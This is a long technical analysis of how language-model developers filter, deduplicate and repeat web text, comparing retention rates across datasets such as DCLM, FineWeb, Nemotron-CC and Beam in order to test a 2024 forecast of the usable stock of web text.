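Because developers have no established way to calculate how much poor text is worth a given amount of good text, they pick a quality threshold and discard everything below it. The 2024 forecast estimated that 10% to 40% of web text is usable, based on two small studies. The share developers keep is a better test of that estimate than those studies, but it needs careful comparison because published retention rates range from under 1% to more than 75%, depending largely on the starting pool.

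### From 240 trillion tokens to one trillion

The *DataComp-LM* project began with every page that Common Crawl collected from 2013 to 2022 and left out later crawls to avoid text written by language models. The extracted text formed a pool of 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens, in all languages and with duplicates included. The finished dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the pool.

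Even before filtering, the size of the pool depends on the extraction program, which has to separate a page's writing from its menus, buttons and links. *DataComp-LM* reproduces one extraction in which a page of answers about hyphens and dashes ends with a list of unrelated questions and the names of dozens of sister sites. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) ran several extractors on the same 10,000 files from a late-2025 crawl. Resiliparse, the program used for DCLM, produced 279 billion tokens, 55 billion of them in English. Trafilatura, a stricter program, produced 137 billion, 36 billion of them in English. A small model trained on the Trafilatura text scored 43.3, compared with 40.9 for one trained on the Resiliparse text. Trafilatura had in effect removed half of the pool before any filter ran, and retention rates calculated from its output do not include that loss.

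The next steps are a language filter and hand-written rules. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied DCLM's filters separately to a random sample of the pool. The English filter alone left 28.2% of the tokens, a rule against repetitive pages left 45.3%, and a rule requiring at least two occurrences of common English words left 50.4%. The English filter and all of RefinedWeb's rules together left 13%, which would be about 31 trillion tokens of the full pool. Most of the loss up to this point comes from the English filter. The rules keep about 46% of English tokens, well below the 70% that Villalobos and colleagues reported for RefinedWeb. However, RefinedWeb's text was extracted with Trafilatura, so it had less clutter to remove.

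To deduplicate the remaining text, the DCLM pipeline keeps a compact record of every run of 13 tokens it has processed, and removes paragraphs and documents made up mostly of runs already in the record. For practical reasons, it does this separately in ten parts of the pool, so ten copies of a page can survive if each is in a different part. In a test with slightly different settings, dividing the pool into 32 parts gave a projected final dataset of 3.9 trillion tokens, while deduplicating it as a whole gave 1.3 trillion. The smaller dataset produced a slightly better model.

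Finally, a classifier keeps the highest-scoring 10% of documents. In *DataComp-LM*, looser cutoffs gave worse models, with the main score falling from 41.0 at 10% to 39.8 at 15% and 38.7 at 20%. But the project's standard pool for a model of this size holds 7.85 trillion tokens, and the model trains on only 138 billion. A developer can therefore discard 98% of the pool and still have nearly enough text for a single pass. A developer who needs 15 trillion tokens would need far more text to survive filtering.

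*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) estimates that removing near-duplicates from the whole of DCLM-Baseline would leave only about 1 trillion of its 3.8 trillion tokens, or 0.4% of the pool from which it was filtered.

### Why FineWeb kept its duplicates

Penedo and colleagues could have removed far more duplicates from FineWeb than they did. They extracted text from 96 crawls with Trafilatura, then applied an English filter and Gopher's rules, which left 36 trillion tokens. At first, they deduplicated all the crawls together, from newest to oldest, which left 4 trillion tokens. To their surprise, models trained on this text were hardly better than models trained on the text before deduplication, and clearly worse than models trained on RefinedWeb.

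They looked for the cause in a crawl from 2013, from which this procedure had removed about 90% of the text. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that remained and another on 171 billion tokens of the removed text, after deduplicating it within that crawl. The model trained on the removed text performed better. The remaining text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

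The procedure deduplicated crawls from newest to oldest. If a good article stayed online for ten years, the procedure kept the copy in a recent crawl and deleted the older ones. This left the older crawls with pages that had soon disappeared and that nobody had copied. The article was still in the dataset, but it counted no more than a keyword list that had appeared once. Penedo and colleagues suspect that deduplication helps mainly by removing pages with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing pages with fewer than about 100 copies can do harm. They therefore deduplicated each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and produced models as good as those trained on RefinedWeb. Deduplicating DCLM's whole pool at once may have avoided this damage because a strict classifier then removed most of the junk.

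The better count for a forecast is 4 trillion tokens, because the 20 trillion include the same articles many times. Multiplying the larger count by a repetition factor would count repetition twice.

Further rules reduced the 20 trillion tokens to the 15 trillion in the published FineWeb. Penedo and colleagues applied most of C4's rules, which removed about 7% of the text in a test crawl. They left out C4's rule about final punctuation, which alone would have removed about 30%. Three rules of their own removed another 22%. The educational classifier then kept 1.3 trillion tokens, or 9% of FineWeb, as FineWeb-Edu. Su and colleagues count only 0.2 trillion unique tokens among these. A looser version of FineWeb-Edu has 1.1 trillion unique tokens.

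### Good text that filters discard

Su and colleagues at NVIDIA objected that DCLM and FineWeb-Edu gain their high test scores by removing around 90% of the data. That figure covers only the classifier step, since earlier steps had already removed most of the raw crawl. They worried because developers now train models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens, which would take 15 passes over a dataset with 1 trillion unique tokens. Their own dataset, Nemotron-CC, draws on 99 crawls and has 4.4 trillion unique tokens, plus 1.9 trillion tokens of text that a language model rewrote.

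Part of the gain came from using another extraction program, jusText. On 13 crawls, after deduplication and the usual rules, it yielded 1,380 billion tokens, compared with 994 billion from Trafilatura. Among pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier scored 3 or higher, jusText yielded 28.6% more tokens than Trafilatura (104 billion versus 80 billion).

The usual rules were only a little better than random deletion at sparing high-scoring pages. Without the rules, jusText yielded 1,804 billion tokens, including 127 billion from high-scoring pages. The rules removed 18.1% of the high-scoring text and about 24% of everything else. They may catch faults that the classifier misses, but Su and colleagues also tested the effect of exempting high-scoring pages from them. In models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on 1 trillion tokens, the exemption raised accuracy on MMLU from 54.1% to 57.5%,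 while the average on their other tests barely changed, from 60.9% to 60.6%.

Classifiers lose good text too, if only because they label different text as good. In one crawl, the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers together selected 11.4 million documents, but their selections overlapped on only 10% of them. Su and colleagues write that each classifier has a recall of around 10%, but the figures they cite, 8% for FineWeb-Edu and 11% for DCLM, appear to be the shares of all tokens that each classifier labels as high quality. Recall normally means the share of all good text that a classifier finds, which is unknown here. If the only good text were the 25% that Su and colleagues' own method selects, the DCLM classifier's recall would be about 44%.

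That method combines the DCLM classifier with two new ones. Each classifier ranks all documents and sorts them into 20 groups of equal size. A document gets the best of its three group numbers, so a high ranking from one classifier is enough. The method labeled 25% of the text as high quality, more than twice as much as FineWeb-Edu or DCLM selected. Models trained on that text were no less accurate, averaging 59.4% on ten tests, compared with 59.0% for FineWeb-Edu's selection and 58.4% for DCLM's.

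Su and colleagues took a partly trained model, continued its training with extra text from one of the 20 groups at a time, and compared the test results. They used these results to merge the groups into five quality levels.

| Quality level | Tokens (billions) | Share of unique tokens |
|---|---|---|
| High | 553 | 12.6% |
| Medium-high | 504 | 11.5% |
| Medium | 2,023 | 46.2% |
| Medium-low | 894 | 20.4% |
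| Low | 402 | 9.2% |

Nemotron-CC's developers applied the hand-written rules only to the lower quality levels. They first compared datasets by training models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each, 73% of them from the dataset under test. The model trained on all of Nemotron-CC averaged 57.8% on the ten tests, compared with 57.0% for DCLM and 53.2% for FineWeb-Edu. A smaller, high-quality version of Nemotron-CC reached 60.1%. The developers also trained a model of the same size on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. It averaged 64.7%, slightly ahead of the 64.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on the same number of tokens.

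These results show that a much larger dataset can match a strictly filtered one, but rewritten text makes up 30% of Nemotron-CC and almost half of its high-quality version, so they don't show how much the additional web pages contributed. The comparison of classifiers is clearer evidence that strict filters discard useful pages.

### Technical pages in the Beam dataset

Filtering rules written for ordinary prose work especially badly on technical pages, because equations and code contain few common English words, many symbols and a good deal of legitimate repetition. The AI company Reflection measured this effect while building a dataset for Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, and its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives unusually complete figures for each step.

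Reflection started with 245 billion web pages from commercial suppliers and a part of Common Crawl that it considered valuable. Removing exact copies left 97 billion. Reflection then used classifiers to pick out pages about mathematics, code and other technical subjects, and applied separate filtering rules to each group. The table leaves out the remaining non-English pages, which Reflection processed separately.

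| Web text (trillions of tokens) | Exact copies removed | Near-duplicates removed | After rules | After classifiers | Share of deduplicated text kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 55% |
| Code | 2.42 | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 39% |
| Science and engineering | 6.91 | 3.99 | 3.38 | 2.29 | 57% |
| Other English | 100.8 | 47.0 | 14.9 | 6.7 | 14% |
| Total | 111.0 | 52.7 | 19.5 | 9.7 | 18% |

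As a check, Reflection applied the standard Gopher-style rules to the technical web pages in its final training mixture. The rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each technical category, about 1.8 trillion in all. That is more than all the unique text in DCLM-Baseline and 13% of the 13.7 trillion unique tokens in the final mixture, which also includes code repositories and scanned PDFs. The test covers only pages that Reflection had already chosen, and it doesn't measure how much worse Beam would be without the removed text.

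Reflection also found the common classifiers unreliable. It assembled a small set of pages that were clearly good or bad but likely to confuse a classifier, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. The DCLM classifier ranked a good page above a bad one 65% of the time and FineWeb-Edu's 52%, where guessing would give 50%. Reflection's own classifier scored 91%, though Reflection had trained it on labels from a judge that Reflection had also tuned to recognize quality. More persuasively, models trained on text selected by the DCLM classifier needed about 35% more compute to predict general web text as well as models trained on text selected by Reflection's.

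### Cleaning a page before judging it

Filters lose some good text when they delete a whole page because of its worst lines. Gowtham and colleagues compared rules that delete documents with rules that mostly delete individual lines. Of the same 42.4 billion tokens of deduplicated English text, the document rules kept 23.4 billion and the line rules kept 27.2 billion. Models trained on the line-filtered text scored 45.5 on average, compared with 44.2 for models trained on the document-filtered text. The difference is modest, and the models were small, with 530 million parameters.

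Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Fine PT-PT Web*, which uses pages from Arquivo.pt, Portugal's web archive. Before applying any quality rules, they deleted repeated lines and lines with fewer than ten letters. In a test collection, this raised the number of documents that survived filtering by 19%, from 9.2 million to 10.9 million. The same step would probably remove enough short lines for the sewing machine thread to pass the filter.

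Vinagre and colleagues also tried exempting high-scoring pages from the rules, as NVIDIA had done, but this kept only 0.4% more documents. Perhaps the cleaning had already fixed most of the high-scoring pages that would have failed the rules. NVIDIA's result may therefore reflect untidy extraction as much as the rules.

### Retention rates and their denominators

Each dataset's retention rate measures something slightly different. DCLM's 1.6% is a share of all text in all languages, including every repeat visit to the same page, while FineWeb-Edu's 9% is a share of English text that had already passed several filters. The same text can also make up a different share when the total is defined differently. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-H* (2025), a report on models trained partly on Nemotron-CC, lists the "high" level as 8.8% of the dataset instead of 12.6% because it includes rewritten text in the total.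 Some projects count documents and others count tokens. Projects also define duplicates differently. FineWeb's method targets documents that are at least 75% alike, while Lee and colleagues required 80%.

The forecast's usable share is a fraction of deduplicated web text, so a retention rate tests that figure only if it is measured on text that has been deduplicated but not yet filtered for quality.

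| Dataset and filters | Tokens kept | Starting pool | Share kept | Tests the 10–40%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM, English filter only | about 68 trillion | 240 trillion, all languages, with duplicates | 28% | No |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | The same 240 trillion | 1.6% | No |
| DCLM-Baseline, unique tokens | 1.0 trillion | The same 240 trillion | 0.4% | No |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 15 trillion, English, already filtered | 9% | No |
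| Nemotron-CC, top two levels | 1.06 trillion | 4.4 trillion, English, deduplicated, partly filtered | 24% | Roughly |
| Nemotron-CC test, usual rules | 1.38 trillion | 1.80 trillion, English, deduplicated, 13 crawls | 76% | Yes |
| FLUX, rules | 27 billion | 42 billion, English, deduplicated sample | 64% | Yes |
| Beam, rules | 19.5 trillion | 52.7 trillion, mostly English, deduplicated | 37% | Yes |
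| Beam, rules and classifiers | 9.7 trillion | The same 52.7 trillion | 18% | Yes |

Rules alone keep between 37% and 76% of deduplicated English text. The shares kept are much closer together when projects add a classifier. Beam keeps 18%. The FLUX classifier keeps 27% of what the rules leave, or about 17% overall, and the DCLM pipeline would keep about 14% of the same text. Nemotron-CC's top two quality levels would be roughly a fifth of its text before the rules. These shares are all within the forecast's range and close to its middle value of 20%, so the assumption holds up better than the evidence originally given for it.

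The agreement partly reflects what developers wanted. Reflection kept the top 45% of ordinary English pages in its last step because it needed enough text for a long training run, and it might have kept less for a shorter one. The forecast's standard is also looser than a developer's, since it requires only that the text do no significant harm. By that standard, the upper limit of 40% looks too low. Nemotron-CC retains about 78% of its deduplicated text, and the model trained on it did as well as the one trained on DCLM, although rewritten pages helped. The forecast's raw stock of 510 trillion tokens would yield 92 trillion usable tokens at 18% retention and almost 400 trillion at 78%.

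Duplicates lower the share of the web that survives filtering, since the forecast doesn't subtract them from the raw stock. In Reflection's data, near-duplicates made up 53% of the tokens left after exact copies were removed. Beam's 9.7 trillion tokens are 9% of the 111 trillion that Reflection had before it removed near-duplicates. If Google's index had as many near-duplicates, a filter as strict as Beam's would leave less than the forecast's lower limit of 10%. The index probably has fewer, because many of the copies in Common Crawl come from repeat visits to one address, which an index lists once. But Reflection started with pages it had reason to think were better than average, so its filters might keep a smaller share of the ordinary web.

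### Other languages

Almost all of this evidence concerns English, while the forecast covers every language. English accounts for about 45% of Common Crawl's pages but only 28% of the tokens in the DCLM pool, in part because tokenizers built mainly for English split other languages into more pieces. If the 28% share is right, a developer who uses only English has a raw stock of about 144 trillion tokens, rather than 510 trillion. If 20% of that stock were usable, 29 trillion tokens would remain, compared with about 100 trillion across all languages if the same share were usable in each.

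Removing the English filter wouldn't be enough to recover the rest, because the other rules were also designed for English. A well-edited Portuguese article can fail the test for words such as "the" and "with". Chinese is normally written without spaces between words, so a rule that counts words by spaces will misjudge the length of a Chinese text. Developers have to choose new word lists and thresholds for each language, and a classifier trained on English examples may not work at all.

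Vinagre and colleagues filtered archived web content for European Portuguese text, using a Portuguese word list and thresholds that other researchers had adapted to the language. They started with 5.4 billion archived items from 1997 to 2024. Removing Brazilian and pornographic addresses left 3.4 billion, of which 1.7 billion yielded text. The language filter and rules reduced these to 731 million, and deduplication within each collection left 148 million. A quality classifier and another round of deduplication, this time across collections, left 24.6 million documents with 41 billion tokens.

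The final dataset contains less than 0.5% of the original items, but this figure doesn't measure the quality of Portuguese writing. The archive revisits news sites every day, so deduplication within collections alone removed 80% of the documents that had passed the rules. The pipeline also discards Brazilian text on purpose. Its language filter requires an estimated probability of about 80% that a page is European Portuguese. Because the two varieties are so similar, the filter probably removes some European pages too. A developer who wanted Portuguese of any kind would count much of the discarded text as usable.

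Even well-filtered text in languages other than English may have little effect on demand. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists 5.5 trillion unique tokens of English web text and 1.7 trillion in other languages. Reflection trained on the English pages about 1.5 times on average, but used only 1.2 trillion tokens of the filtered multilingual text, which made up 5% of the training mixture.

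## Whether to repeat the best text or admit more

How much text a developer keeps depends partly on how much the training run needs. If a strict filter leaves too little, the developer can train on the remaining text several times or loosen the filter to include pages it had rejected.

Suppose a developer needs 10 trillion tokens for a training run and has a deduplicated pool of that size, from which a classifier has picked the best 1 trillion. The developer can train on the best trillion ten times or on the whole pool once. Either way, the model reads the best trillion at least once, so the options differ only in the other 9 trillion tokens of training, which can be nine more passes over the best text or one pass over the text that the classifier rejected. Repetition is better if a repeated good token is worth more, on average, than a new rejected one.

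Under the repetition formula behind the 2024 forecast, the nine extra passes are worth about 6.8 trillion fresh tokens, so a repeated token is worth on average 76% of a fresh one. Repeating the good text is therefore better unless a rejected token is worth at least 76% of a fresh good one. The table extends the calculation to larger budgets with the same pool, on the assumption that good and poor text lose value at the same rate when repeated and that a mixture is worth the average of its parts.

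| Training budget (trillions of tokens) | Epochs over the best trillion | Epochs over the whole pool | Value of a rejected token at which the options tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 76% of a good token |
| 30 | 30 | 3 | 43% |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 12% |

With a budget of 100 trillion tokens, admitting text worth only an eighth as much as the best text is better than training on the best text 100 times. Chai and Xiong measured less benefit from repetition, and their results would put the break-even point for a budget of 10 trillion tokens at 50% of the best text's value or lower.

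### The claim that the threshold depends on compute

The idea that a developer should loosen the filter as compute grows comes from research on images. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) studied CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with their captions. They started with 128 million captioned images from the web and kept the roughly 10% that best fit their captions, using a filter like the one behind LAION, a popular public dataset.

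Filtering raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points when training lasted for 128 million samples, enough for the model to see each filtered image about ten times. Beyond about 450 million samples, the unfiltered data gave better results. By then, the model trained on filtered data had seen each image about 35 times, while the model trained on unfiltered data had seen each image three or four times.

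To predict where such crossings occur, Goyal and colleagues divided the images into groups by quality and measured how quickly a model's error fell when it trained on each. The error after n samples follows a curve of the form

$$\text{error} = a\,n^{b} + d$$

where b is negative, and a more negative b means faster learning. They assumed that b shrinks by half after every τ repetitions:

$$b_{k+1} = b \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

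The best tenth of the images had a b of −0.18, and the fourth-best tenth had a b of −0.10. If τ were four, four repetitions would bring the best tenth's b to −0.09, making those images slightly less useful than new ones from the fourth-best tenth. Goyal and colleagues found that repeated images became less useful than new, lower-ranked ones at around this point.

In their fitted curves, the top 10% of images works best for up to 100 million samples, the top 20% for between 100 and 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. The switch from 10% to 20% comes after only about eight passes over the best images, compared with 35 before unfiltered data did better. The second tenth is nearly as good as the first, so adding it becomes worthwhile after little repetition. Comparing a strict filter only with no filter can therefore make the strict filter look best even after a looser one would do better.

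The numbers may not apply to text. A CLIP model compares each image with its own caption and with those of other images, so doubling the number of images roughly quadruples the possible comparisons. For this reason, Goyal and colleagues thought the crossing might come later with a larger pool. Developers also routinely train CLIP models for 30 epochs or more, which is rare for language models.

### Ten epochs of strictly filtered text

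In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with language models and got a result more favorable to strict filtering. They used DCLM-Baseline, which consists of the highest-scoring 10% of documents from a version of RefinedWeb. Training for ten epochs on a sample of DCLM-Baseline produced better models than training for one epoch on a RefinedWeb sample ten times as large. This held at every compute budget they compared, provided they adjusted weight decay, which discourages memorization.

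The table gives average scores on 22 tasks for models with 12.6 billion parameters. Each model trained on 252 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline, so the ten-epoch models had about 25 billion unique tokens.

| Epochs | Default weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

With the default weight decay, training for ten epochs gave results 6.1 points worse than a single pass over fresh text. Doubling weight decay reduced the gap to 2.7 points. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay roughly with the square root of the number of epochs, or slightly more than tripling it for ten epochs. In their table, however, doubling works better than tripling at ten epochs, so the rule is only approximate.

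The models trained on RefinedWeb never had to repeat any text. Fang and colleagues expect that if text were much scarcer than compute, many epochs over DCLM-Baseline would do worse than about two over RefinedWeb. They did not test this situation, which corresponds to the lower rows of the first table. Their main comparison also did not include a filter of intermediate strictness, such as one that keeps 30% of documents for three or four epochs. The results of Goyal and colleagues suggest that such a filter could beat both extremes.

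Duplicates also limit how far the ten-epoch result applies to the full DCLM-Baseline dataset. Fang and colleagues drew small random samples from it, and these samples contain few copies of the same page. Only about 1 trillion of the full dataset's 3.8 trillion tokens are unique, so a model trained on all of it for ten epochs would process the average passage about 38 times. If the result holds at that scale, it supports training on about 10 trillion tokens from this dataset, not 38 trillion.

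A developer can also repeat some documents more than others. Fang and colleagues took 280 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline, keeping the original proportion of duplicates, and built several training sets of 138 billion tokens from them. Models with 7 billion parameters scored 40.4 when every selected document could appear up to five times, and 41.2 when the number of copies rose gradually with the document's quality score. When the researchers selected from the full 3.8 trillion tokens, models scored 46.1 with one copy of each of the best documents and 46.0 with a graduated scheme. The differences are small, but they fit the expectation that repetition matters more when good text is scarce.

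### Repetition in German

Scarcity is a more immediate problem in languages other than English. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) started with 496 million German web documents and trained classifiers to recognize coherent writing, useful information and educational value. About 5% of the documents met all three criteria, leaving 28 billion tokens. They then trained models with 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens each, repeating any selection that had fewer tokens than that.

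| German text | Unique tokens used (billions) | Epochs | Average score on six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 100 | 1 | 34.4 |
| Coherent | 100 | 1 | 36.5 |
| Informative | 65 | 1.5 | 38.0 |
| Educational | 33 | 3.0 | 38.6 |
| All three qualities | 28 | 3.6 | 39.2 |
| Another group's strict selection | 21 | 4.8 | 33.1 |

This comparison includes intermediate filters, unlike the main one by Fang and colleagues, and the strictest of the researchers' own filters still did best. Its advantage was largest on easy school science questions, as expected from an educational filter, but it also beat random text on the other five tests. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage from a novel, the coherent text did slightly better, at 38.3% against 37.6%.

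Aynetdinov and colleagues then doubled the budget to 200 billion tokens. Training on the strictest selection, now repeated 7.2 times, still gave better results than training on 200 billion different tokens of randomly selected text. With 100 billion tokens and a 1-billion-parameter model, the strictest selection's lead over random text was 5.1 points, slightly more than the 4.9 points with the smaller model.

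A small selection isn't necessarily a good one, and the one in the last row of the table did poorly. Aynetdinov and colleagues blame the weaker models that the other group used to judge quality. They did no single-epoch training run on this selection, so repetition may also have contributed.

Some developers already choose repetition for English. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 20-billion-parameter model trained in its first stage for four epochs on about 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text from NVIDIA. The developers chose this over one pass through a larger, lower-quality collection because of their earlier experience with repetition, but the report does not compare the two options for this model.

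### Mixing scarce text with fresh text

Developers usually train on several kinds of text, and can repeat a scarce kind without repeating the rest. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained more than 2,000 models with 101 to 805 million parameters on such mixtures. The scarce part was mathematical web pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia, high-scoring web pages, or text in German, French or Swahili. The best results often came from repeating it 15 to 20 times, far more than the roughly four epochs that developers consider safe for a whole dataset.

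The number of repetitions depends on how much of the training run the scarce text fills:

$$\text{repetitions} = \frac{\text{share of training} \times \text{total training tokens}}{\text{unique scarce tokens}}$$

Sedova and colleagues limited the German text for one 539-million-parameter model to 50 million unique tokens. The model trained on about 54 billion tokens, and the best share for German was 1.9%, or about 1 billion tokens, which meant repeating the German text about 20 times. The other 53 billion tokens were fresh English text. Repeating the whole dataset 20 times would have meant training on only 2.7 billion unique tokens.

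The fresh text keeps teaching the model general patterns of language and makes it harder for the model to memorize the German passages. The count of 15 to 20 applies to a small part of the training text and depends on a large supply of fresh text for the rest. The 2024 forecast projects that fresh text will run out, so the count can't replace that forecast's repetition factor of 2 to 5.

The high counts also came mainly from very small collections. In their experiments with Wikipedia and scientific papers, the best count reached about 30 with the smallest collections but stayed below 7 with collections 25 times larger. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found a best count of about five for mathematics and lower counts for code, Wikipedia and medical text. Their scarce text made up between 2.5% and 10% of the training budget before repetition.

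Sedova and colleagues also used mixtures to test where to set a quality threshold. They ranked web pages with the DCLM classifier, took a limited amount of text from the top 1%, top 5%, top 10% or top 20%, and mixed it with unselected pages. To separate the effects of the thresholds, they left the top 1% out of the three broader groups. They trained models with about 100 million parameters and varied the selected text's share of the training run from 10% to 100%.

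Up to about 5 billion training tokens, the top 5% of pages gave the lowest prediction error. After that, the top 10% did better. By 30 billion tokens, the error was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%, even though the top 10% didn't include the very best pages.

The top 1% contained only 26 million tokens. Even at the smallest share they tried, a run of 30 billion tokens repeated it about 115 times. The result therefore shows that more than 100 repetitions are too many, but it is weak evidence about ten. When they made all the groups about five times larger, the top 10% didn't overtake the top 5% until about 14 billion training tokens. With groups ten times the original size, the top 5% stayed ahead for all 30 billion. In a separate test with groups of equal size, the stricter threshold always did better. The best threshold thus depended on how much good text there was relative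 to the length of training.

These errors measure how well the models predicted the examples used to train the classifier. Nait Saada and colleagues found that models that better predict a classifier's reference text don't always do better on tests, so the crossings might occur at different points for a developer who cares about test scores. Sedova and colleagues' scaling formula is also less reliable for quality than for languages or subjects. The share of selected text it recommended was typically off by a factor of about three.

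### Different ratios and real disagreements

Most of these results are compatible, because the experiments cover very different amounts of repetition.

| Comparison | Unique strict tokens per parameter | Epochs over the strict text | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aynetdinov and colleagues, 350 million parameters | 80 | 3.6 and 7.2 | Strict |
| Fang and colleagues, 12.6 billion parameters | 2 | 10 | Strict |
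| Goyal and colleagues, images | – | more than about 35 | Loose |
| Sedova and colleagues, top 1% against top 10% | 0.3 | at least 115 | Loose |

Strict selection gave better results than looser selection at up to ten epochs and worse results at 35 or more. The exact crossover point would depend on the filters and the tests, but the studies in the table could all be correct.

The number of epochs isn't a full measure of how hard a developer is working the text, because a large model memorizes it more easily than a small one. Chai and Xiong found that a single ratio accounts well for the damage from repetition in their experiments:

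$$z = \frac{\text{epochs} - 1}{\text{unique tokens per parameter}}$$

The extra error compared with fresh text was nearly proportional to z. The German model with 350 million parameters had a z of about 0.08 after 7.2 epochs, while the ten-epoch model of Fang and colleagues had a z of 4.5, more than 50 times as high. By this measure, their result is the more surprising of the two, and the higher z helps explain why weight decay mattered so much.

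In the opening example, a compute-optimal model for 10 trillion tokens has 500 billion parameters. Training it for ten epochs on 1 trillion tokens gives the same z of 4.5. A model with 33 billion parameters and the same training budget would have a z of only 0.3. A developer who trains a smaller model than the compute-optimal rule recommends can therefore use a stricter filter.

The ratio of unique text to model size also explains why two studies appear to disagree about how the best number of epochs changes with model size. Chai and Xiong kept the amount of unique text fixed and found that the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Li and colleagues found that it rose slightly with model size, but they gave larger models proportionally more unique text. Forecasts of exhaustion are closer to the fixed-text case, because models grow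 much faster than the supply of writing.

Some of the disagreements are harder to explain. Li and colleagues found that subjects on which a model makes smaller prediction errors can be repeated more, while Chai and Xiong found that more predictable sources lose value faster when repeated. Chai and Xiong compared repeated text with new text from the same source, whereas Li and colleagues replaced ordinary web pages with repeated text. A repeated page of mathematics could be much worse than a new page of mathematics and still better than an ordinary web page. This difference in baselines may reconcile the findings, but nobody has tested whether it does.

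Researchers also disagree about whether the best threshold loosens as compute grows when no text is repeated. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) ranked web pages by their similarity to test questions and trained more than 500 models. They report that the best share of text to keep rises from 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to 30% at 10²³, even with a single epoch, apparently because larger models benefit more from variety. Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear trend in their experiments and suspect that the difference comes from extrapolation.

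That suspicion is reasonable, since the curves were fitted to models trained with less than 10²² FLOP. If the trend continued, the best share of text to keep would reach 100% at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a developer would have no use for a classifier at that scale. Mohri and colleagues report a stronger trend, in which even unfiltered web text eventually becomes the best choice. But the case for a looser threshold when text is scarce requires neither finding, only that text lose value after enough repetitions in training, as it did in the experiments of Goyal and colleagues, Fang and colleagues, and Chai and Xiong.

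### What a forecast should count as usable

The 2024 forecast treats the usable share and the repetition factor as independent, but in practice a developer chooses them together. If the deduplicated web held 500 trillion tokens, a training run of 10 trillion could use the best 2% once or the best 0.5% four times. A run of 400 trillion would need 80% of the web for a single epoch, or 20% for four epochs. A filter that suits one run can therefore be too loose or too strict for another.

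The retention rates of existing datasets are therefore weak evidence about when text will run out. Reflection kept 18% of its web text for a model trained in 2026. A developer with the same pool and ten times the budget would have more reason to accept lower-scoring pages. A forecast that holds the retained share at today's level will tend to underestimate the stock available when demand reaches it. Counting the additional pages at full value would overestimate the stock, since a model learns less from them.

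A developer can also gain only so much by repeating a fixed selection. Chai and Xiong predict that, with 1 billion unique tokens, error is lowest for a model with 297 million parameters trained for 5.6 epochs. Beyond that point, within the range they studied, more compute makes the model worse, whether it is spent on a larger model or longer training. If the same ratios held for 1 trillion unique tokens, the limit would be about 300 billion parameters and 5.6 trillion training tokens. That is a thousandfold extrapolation from one training recipe, and stronger weight decay would probably raise the limit. A developer who reaches it has to improve the recipe or find more text, and the most readily available text is what the filter rejected.

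The usable stock therefore depends on the training budget. Suppose a rejected token in the opening example is worth half as much as a good one. By the first table, a developer with a budget of 10 trillion tokens should use only the best trillion, while one with a budget of 30 trillion should use all 10 trillion tokens in the same pool.

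## Whether any web text is unusable for a large enough model

If developers with larger compute budgets should loosen their filters, there may be a budget at which they should stop filtering altogether. Mohri and colleagues trained models on random samples of Common Crawl, with and without the usual filters, and concluded that with enough compute "the best data filter is no data filter." If they are right, no web text is strictly unusable, and quality thresholds are needed only because compute is limited.

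### The lowest error a dataset allows

Most comparisons of filters fix the size of the model and the length of training. Mohri and colleagues asked how low prediction error can go on a dataset D if the developer may choose any number of parameters M and any number of training tokens N:

$$\text{best error}(D) = \min_{M,\,N}\ \text{error}(D, M, N)$$

Asking whether any web text is unusable for a large enough model favors large datasets, because a model soon learns all it can from a small one. The question is still reasonable for a future in which developers have plenty of compute and little text.

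Mohri and colleagues drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the 240-trillion-token DCLM pool. They trained models with 15 million, 80 million, 330 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on these samples, tuning the length of training and the weight decay. They measured how well each model predicted text from the English part of C4, from FineWeb-Edu and from Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written texts. All three test sets are fairly clean English, so they should have favored the models trained on filtered text.

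### Unfiltered text against five filters

Mohri and colleagues applied all five filters to the smallest sample, where training runs were cheapest.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left from 670 million |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| No excessive repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| All of RefinedWeb's rules | 13% | 87 million |
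| Full DCLM-Baseline pipeline | 2.1% | 14 million |

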